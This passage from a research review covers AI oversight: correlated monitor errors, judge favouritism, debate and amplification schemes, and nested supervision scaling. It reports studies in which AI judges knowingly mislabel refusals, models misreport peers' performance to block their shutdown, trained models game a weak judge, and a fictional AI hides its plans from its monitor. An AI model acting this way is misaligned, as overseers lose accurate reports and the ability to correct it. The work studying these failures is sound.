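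Agents that make identical decisions can overload a system. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs that shared limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. But a supervisor running on the same model as the agents is less likely to differ from them, because reading an agent's record gives it much of the same background.

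### Favouritism towards similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. The researchers describe this as a bias towards similar models, but the judges relied on their own knowledge, so mistakes they shared with the models they judged could explain much of it.

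*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated favouritism from quality more carefully. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how much support each family's answers received from its own judge and from the others. Gemma's answers received 54.3% of the available support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the others. All four families showed such a gap, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaging 6.7.

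The gap didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took account of which answers people preferred. Part of it seems to come from familiarity. Judges found text from their own model family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A judge could therefore favour its own family without recognising which model wrote the text. Answer order was a bigger problem than favouritism, as swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

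Some earlier findings of favouritism were probably exaggerated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers on models that prefer their own answers, and added a control group to show what a judge would do from uncertainty alone. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. This makes sense if a model is often unsure about the questions it got wrong, because it may then choose its own wrong answer by guessing. Some evidence of favouritism remained after the correction.

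Models are also more lenient about an action they have just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated actions either in a fresh conversation or in the one where they had taken them. In a coding test, the chance that a working change got a higher rating than a faulty one was 99% in a fresh conversation. It fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the change in a single reply, and to 92% when it rated the change in its next reply. In another test, models reviewing their own work were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the project.

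Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Reviewing the code in a fresh conversation removes the cue that causes the bias. Companies also need to test monitors on actions the same model has just taken, because the bias is weak or absent on stored examples from other models. A monitor that passes only a test on stored examples may do worse in real use.

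### Protecting another model on purpose

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that recognised the correct verdict but gave the wrong one. The judges read 18 simulated records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. They had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers told the judges that "non-compliant" records would serve as negative examples in training, which would discourage future models from refusing.

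Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62–86% of calls. The researchers then reversed the stated consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, and Mythos Preview's fell from 86% to 17%. The records and the correct answer hadn't changed, so the stated consequence must have influenced the labels. In some of their reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal, then chose "compliant" to protect it.

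Models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1–14% of calls. Lynch and colleagues chose records involving values that Claude models often defend, so this result doesn't show that other companies' models are more honest judges in general. Every refusing model was a Claude, so the experiment can't show whether the Claude judges were protecting a similar model or a principle they shared with it. They might have done the same for another company's model that refused for the same reason. In either case, the label would be useless as a measurement.

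When stricter instructions said that any refusal counted as non-compliance, even an ethical one, the Claude judges' error rates fell to 7–23%, but most of the judges also declined to give a label much more often. With the original wording and an explicit option to decline, some judges still gave the wrong label in up to 27% of calls.

Lynch and colleagues also asked an auditing agent to write a report and a label after a longer interaction. Opus 4.6 got the label wrong in all ten runs, but its report described the refusal accurately in at least one. A company may therefore learn more by asking a supervisor for the facts and applying the rule itself. It can also avoid telling the supervisor how it will use the verdict. Leaving that out reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 28%.

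*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes a broader tendency to protect other agents. In some experiments, a model had to grade an agent's work, knowing that a failing grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. The model had information about its past dealings with the agent but was not instructed to protect it. All eight models tested sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown, for example by misreporting an agent's performance, and in some conditions the rate reached 99%. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them, but also for some that hadn't.

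Berkeley RDI, the researchers' institute, stresses in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that "peer-preservation" describes behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness or genuine intent. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may have a general aversion to harming others, or something like solidarity with other AI systems. In later tests, four models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as often as an AI agent facing shutdown, which supports the first explanation. If that explanation is right, a supervisor from a different model family might also be reluctant to report an agent.

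### Would a different model family help?

Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, which is less common in practice. When one copy of a model starts misbehaving in a certain situation, other copies in that situation are likely to do the same, and a monitor running on the same model could be one of them. Using a monitor from a different family should also reduce the kind of favouritism that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it is less effective against shared blind spots.

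Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 cases, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

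9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong in 51 cases; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected in fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In two other sets of cases, the best model was more accurate than the vote, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli chose to include cases on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved.

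*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

Some pairs of models still share far fewer errors than others. In Kohli's main test, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If the two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful records had correlations in this range, both would miss the same 2.4% to 6.4% of harmful records. A company should therefore measure the overlap on records like its own instead of assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes.

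A weaker model from another family can be a better second monitor than a stronger one from the same family, even when it would be a poor replacement for the main monitor. Suppose the main monitor misses 10% of harmful records. If a second monitor from the same family also misses 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the pair misses 8.2%. If the second monitor comes from another family and misses 20%, but the correlation is only 0.3, the pair misses 5.6%. If that weaker monitor missed 40% with the same correlation, the pair would miss 8.4%, slightly more than the same-family pair. The correlations here are illustrative, not measured.

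This calculation assumes that the company reviews any record that either monitor flags, so it would also have to review both monitors' false alarms. If each monitor independently flagged 5% of harmless records, together they would flag nearly 10%.

Goel and colleagues also found that larger models trained on smaller models' labels learned more when the two made different mistakes, apparently because the smaller models had knowledge that the larger ones lacked.

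Giving supervisors different evidence can help, as can using different models. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that supervisors built like the agents can inherit their biases and fail together, so adding levels of supervision isn't enough. They recommend independent ways of observing the agents and separate authority for different supervisors. They did not test the proposal, but the payment example shows why it could work. The bank statements would reveal the double charges even if every model had overlooked the fault.

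### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

Another approach is to divide decisions so that no single agent can cause harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines "peer k-oversight" as an arrangement in which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. An agent is responsible if, at some point before the harm, it could have guaranteed a safe outcome whatever the others did. An arrangement with (k + 1)-oversight protects against k rogue agents working together, because at least one agent outside their group could have prevented the harm.

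In their example, six factories take turns, each dumping one load of pollutant into one of three lakes, A, B or C. Factories 1 and 4 can use lake A or B, factories 2 and 5 can use B or C, and factories 3 and 6 can use C or A. The fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. An agent called Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber controls 2 and 5, and Green controls 3 and 6.

After the first three factories have dumped their loads, there are two possibilities:

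1. Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads, and all the fish will survive.
2. One lake has two loads, another has one, and the third has none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger. Its fish will die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it use it, and different agents control those factories.

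Suppose Red and Amber have each put a load in lake B. The fish there will die only if Red also sends factory 4's load there and Amber also sends factory 5's. Either agent could save the fish by choosing another lake, so both are responsible if the fish die. The arrangement therefore has two-oversight and protects against any one rogue agent.

How well the arrangement protects against ordinary mistakes depends on whether the agents make them independently. If Red and Amber each have a 10% chance of wrongly choosing lake B at this point, and their errors are independent, the fish die 1% of the time. If both agents run on the same model and always make the mistake together, the fish die 10% of the time. The arrangement has two-oversight in both cases, because an agent counts as responsible if it could have prevented the harm, even if it was unlikely to. For the same reason, adding more copies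 of the model could satisfy a higher k without making the fish much safer.

Mohsen and Naumov also prove that whenever some division of the decisions provides k-oversight, k agents are enough to provide it. In the example, one agent could control factories 1 to 3 and another factories 4 to 6. Either could then save the fish by spreading its three loads evenly. A company would need only two models whose errors rarely coincide, which should be easier to find than three.

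The definition also assumes that agents know enough to use their power. In the payment example, either agent could have prevented the double charges by changing its own rule, so the software had two-oversight against this fault. The double charges happened anyway because neither agent knew there was anything to prevent.

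## Can supervision be built from small checks or stacked in levels?

Perhaps no supervisor needs to understand everything a group of agents has done. If each part of the work is small enough for some checker to understand, and other checkers examine how the parts fit together, the checkers might reach a sound judgement that none could reach alone. A related hope is to stack supervisors in levels, so that each oversees something only slightly stronger than itself. Researchers have worked out several such schemes since 2018, but they have also found faults that can pass every check.

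### Three ways to judge a 500-page plan

Suppose a group of agents has written a 500-page plan for moving a hospital to a new building. The hospital's director must approve the plan but has time to read only 20 pages carefully. According to page 60, the old building's backup generator leaves on Tuesday. According to page 410, the last intensive-care patients leave on Thursday. Each page is sensible by itself, but under the plan those patients would have no backup power for two days.

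Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, builds a judge of long plans out of a judge of short ones:

1. Developers train a model to judge 20 pages as the director would.
2. The director judges a 100-page chapter with the help of five copies of that model, deciding what to ask each copy and combining their answers.
3. Developers train a new model to reach the same verdicts on chapters directly, without the five copies.
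4. The director judges the whole plan with the help of five copies of the new model.

This process would produce HCH, Christiano's idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, if training lost nothing and the rounds never ended. With enough copies of the director, HCH could split the plan into 50 ten-page pieces and have a copy compare each of the 1,225 pairs, so one copy would see both page 60 and page 410.

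Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains assistants to help the judge. The director might start with assistants for narrow jobs, such as listing everything that leaves the old building by date. People can judge that work directly. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its scores become the reward for training the assistants. The director then judges whole plans with the assistants' help, and those judgements train another reward model, which scores the agents that write the plans. The list of departures would put the generator and the patients a few lines apart.

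In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue before a judge. One attacks the plan by claiming that intensive care will have no emergency power on Wednesday. The other replies that the hospital is renting a generator. The critic answers that the rental starts on Friday and cites page 388. The director can settle the matter by reading that page. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software, in which an argument about a large code change narrows to which version of a library the company runs.

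In theory, such a judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate's transcript that a judge has to inspect to reach the correct verdict, and finds that the number is small even for complex problems. But the debaters have to focus the argument on the relevant part, which requires the critic to know where the fault is.

### Faults that lie between the parts

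The generator fault shows that whether checkers catch a problem depends heavily on the questions they receive. If the director asks five copies to check one chapter each, all five may approve despite the fault. The director also has to ask what each chapter assumes about the others. HCH can avoid the problem by comparing every pair of pieces, but a real hospital would have to pay for each comparison.

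Debate gives the critic a reason to look for such combinations, but the rules of a debate can keep the critic from challenging them. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments from around 2020 with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but together implied something misleading. The rules made the debaters pick one claim to argue about, so the honest debater had no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything in that round. The honest debater could then attack the step from the claims to the conclusion.

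The same remedy would work for the hospital. Besides the people or models who check individual chapters, someone would be responsible for checking whether the chapters, even if each is sound, work together as a plan.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A few faulty steps make the conclusion of such an argument wrong. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty steps.

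Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no factor below a certain number X and none above X. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors, and that would take far more computation than either debater has. Splitting the statements into smaller ranges leaves the honest debater with the same difficulty.

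In this case the honest debater could point out that factoring is known to be hard, so a failure to find a factor proves little. Debaters seldom have such a clear warning to point to in ordinary arguments. Suppose the case for the hospital plan has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest critic who can't find it either can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound plan, so the judge usually can't tell which plan is flawed.

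The judge's chances are much better if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If at least 200 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, a judge who checks 20 steps of a failed argument will find at least one fault about 99% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments on those questions were also long. Two had reached about 30 claims each before they were half complete, and the judge sometimes had to distinguish a claim that was almost certain from one that was 96% likely. Earlier proofs for debate had avoided the problem of obfuscated arguments by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may verify arguments too large for unaided people, but perhaps only ones that are small compared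 with the computation used in training. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small.

This can happen without intentional deception. A group of agents may sincerely conclude, after thousands of small judgements, that its plan is safe, while an equally capable critic may have only a suspicion that it isn't.

### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a reply in which the critic no longer has to find the fault. Their prover–estimator debate works as follows:

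1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover claims that this probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains if these imply that the earlier probability was off in the direction it named.
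4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover's reward in the last round is

a × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and v is 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high, and 0 if it called p about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount. In earlier rounds, an answer based on the estimator's new probabilities replaces v. Rewards grow from round to round, so the estimator can't come out ahead by giving false probabilities early and honest ones later.

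Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. The prover gains nothing by hiding the false subclaim, because the estimator only needs to be as uncertain as the situation warrants.

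Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under certain conditions, and that an estimator with about as much computation as the prover can prevent a dishonest prover from profiting on average. An earlier version of the main theorem defined one of the conditions, stability, incorrectly, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most

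ρ × ε

A smaller ρ (rho) means a more stable argument. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Removing the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all the studies, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all of ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 64 for the drug claim and 1,000 for the ten subclaims.

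The honest prover must also know the correct answers to all its subclaims. It can't offer many at once, because the proof's limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average, so training should lead the prover to answer correctly in most cases, but the judge could still be wrong about a particular plan.

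The stability condition is a serious restriction for safety, because the claim "nothing in this plan will go badly wrong" is false if any one part does. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell a good plan from a bad one, but when the argument for a plan is unstable, prover–estimator debate can't distinguish a sound version from a flawed one, so it rejects both. This protects the hospital from a bad plan but may also deprive it of a good one.

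The prover can sometimes make its case more stable by adding independent evidence. In the paper's software example, it supplies enough tests that the program probably works even if the estimator has low confidence in each one. The hospital could rehearse the move or keep a second generator, so that patients would be safe even if one date in the plan were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that proof-checking software could handle mathematical claims, which often depend on every step.

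### What happens with real judges

The theory assumes that a judge can recognise the truth once the argument is small enough. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known science and technology. By design, about half of the judges started with the wrong belief about the topic. Among people who each read one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

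Debate therefore helped people, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may have been chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When copies of one model deliberated, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true.

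Style can also influence a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for jargon or longer answers. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. The researchers kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one of six models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

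An agent in training has thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model awarding the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When the trained model also acted as a critic of the solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held up as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

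But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew very long, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. That is enough to explain the conflict between pages 60 and 410, but may not be enough for a fault that runs through many pages.

A judge may also go wrong by trusting the model it is supposed to check. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about this risk and reports two studies of it. In one, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a model that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's original answers.

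Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. Supervisors are there to catch such errors, so this result is more encouraging than the overall accuracy.

In the other study, 106 people answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Some also received a list of things to look into, written by the model. The list didn't help. People who received it averaged 73%, and the others averaged 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. The models dated from 2023, and more capable ones would probably leave fewer contradictions that non-experts could spot. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply accepting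 the model's answers. By that standard, a tree of checkers could look thorough and still add nothing if each checker mostly confirmed what it had received.

### Wentworth's objections

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that dividing problems will work in general. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. But a scheme that relies on division must also divide every subproblem, and a single one that can't be divided could ruin the result.

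He also expects a very large tree of copies to select messages for persuasiveness rather than truth, which can happen even if every copy means well. Suppose a copy deep in the tree ignores its task and reports that the director urgently needs to know something, with a persuasive argument attached. The copy above passes the message on because it is persuasive, and so does the next. The larger the tree, the more such messages it produces, and the most persuasive ones reach the director.

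Wei Dai questioned whether experience with human organisations carries over to HCH. Economists usually explain the failures of firms and markets by the different interests of the people in them, but the copies of one person in HCH would have the same interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. People can share a goal and still not know whose work caused a success or a failure. Experiments with agents support Wentworth. In the AI consultancy that recommended predatory loans, all the agents ran on the same model and worked for the same client, yet they ignored one another's objections.

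A participant in the discussion suggested checking the tree's messages against frequent experiments, so that some false ones would fail a test before they reached the top. The hospital could do this by switching off the old building's mains power during a rehearsal. This is harder for plans that nobody can safely try out.

Wentworth also objects to any plan that relies on one AI system to restrain another. In *Godzilla Strategies*, he compares this to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He calls such plans brittle because one surprise is enough to ruin them. Researchers can list ways for the plan to fail and fix each one, but he expects it to fail in a way they didn't list, and people may then face two dangerous AI systems.

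Commenters replied that engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, storage systems keep several copies of each file, and error-correcting codes repair damaged data. Others answered that those methods rely on a well-developed theory and on parts that mostly fail independently, and that neither condition holds for AI supervisors. Another commenter said that a weak monitor whose only power is to switch off a stronger system can't do much damage itself. Wentworth mainly objects to plans whose primary safeguard is one AI saving people from another, not to all use of AI in safety work. He thinks most of the safety would have to come from a good understanding of how the systems work. Safety researchers already use AI whenever they search the web, as Eli pointed out to him in *utilizing ai for alignment*, but a search engine doesn't have to restrain anything.

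Defenders of all these schemes also rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. *Debate is efficient with your time* argues that the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, not solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues' results support this for mathematics, where a weaker judge with a critic's help gave useful rewards to a model that had surpassed the judge.

A fault in the plan is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but it is hard to show that the plan has no faults. In a debate, the critic's failure to find a fault counts as evidence that there is none, so the reliability of the verdict on a plan that looks sound depends on how well the critic can find faults.

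### Supervisors in levels

In nested oversight, a weak supervisor that people trust oversees a somewhat stronger model. If that succeeds, the stronger model is trusted to supervise a still stronger one. One commenter on Wentworth's essay compared this to starting with an ordinary policeman, who trains a slightly more capable one, and so on. Another replied that a hundred links between the policeman and Godzilla would only add places for something to go wrong.

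Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this disagreement. They treat oversight as a game in which a supervisor tries to catch or stop a model that is usually stronger. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the supervisor's rating in the game and E_H is its opponent's. With equal ratings the supervisor wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, its chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

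Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's skill in one game from its general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assume that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all, and that above this minimum its game rating rises with general ability and then levels off. They had models play four games against each other, fitted this relationship to the results, and estimated how well nested oversight would work with the best number of levels.

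| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | As villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

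The 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates in the other three games were far lower, but a player acting at random would almost never win those games. In all four games, success generally declined as the gap widened.

With more levels, each supervisor faces a smaller gap and is more likely to succeed, but every level has to succeed. The table below applies the Elo formula to two invented games with a total gap of 400 points. In the even game, models of equal general ability have equal chances. In the other, the supervisor has a 600-point advantage, perhaps because it can read its opponent's reasoning.

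| Levels | General gap at each level | Success in the even game | Success with a 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 80 | 0.9% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.03% | 67.7% |

When the game is even, extra levels only add chances to fail. Engels and colleagues show that when the game strongly favours the supervisor, the best number of levels approaches the total gap multiplied by 0.0058, which is about two for a gap of 400 and six for a gap of 1,000. Both commenters were therefore partly right. Small steps help if each supervisor starts with a large advantage, but a hundred steps would be far too many for any gap in these examples.

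A developer may gain more by changing the form of oversight than by adding levels. Engels and colleagues recommend forms in which supervisors improve quickly with general ability and their opponents don't. Debate and Wargames had this property in their tests. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, but mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

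### What accumulates along a chain

Even reliable levels add up to a much less reliable chain. If each of five levels succeeds 90% of the time, and they succeed independently, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. To reach 90% overall, each level would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The risk also accumulates if a company repeats the process for every new generation of models. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of having avoided failure drops below half after seven repetitions. With a 1% chance, that takes 69.

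If the five levels make correlated errors, so that they tend to succeed and fail together, the chain succeeds more than 59% of the time, up to 90%. But a second chain, like a second monitor, adds little protection if it fails on the same cases as the first.

"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, illustrates how a chain of supervisors might fail. A fictional company uses a model called Agent-3 to watch its stronger successor, Agent-4. Agent-4 thinks in a form that Agent-3 can't read, and it plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to the company. Copies of Agent-3 find signs that something is wrong and report them. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company continues despite the warning, and each later model inherits the problem. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it includes a failure that the win rates don't measure,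 in which a supervisor detects a problem and the company ignores its warning.

Engels and colleagues list several other limits of their experiments. They tested one level of supervision at a time and used those results to calculate how chains of levels would perform, but a mistake at one level might make the next level's task harder. The models played a deceptive role because a prompt told them to. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models talked through an escape rather than carrying one out.

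Their calculation also leaves out the number of agents at each level. In "AI 2027", Agent-4 is hundreds of thousands of copies working together, but the calculation treats each level as a single contest. Suppose a level has 100 agents, each with its own supervisor that succeeds 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, all 100 supervisors succeed only 37% of the time. That figure still excludes harm from agents that each did nothing wrong, such as those that wrote pages 60 and 410 of the hospital plan. A higher-level supervisor would catch that fault only if it compared the two pages.
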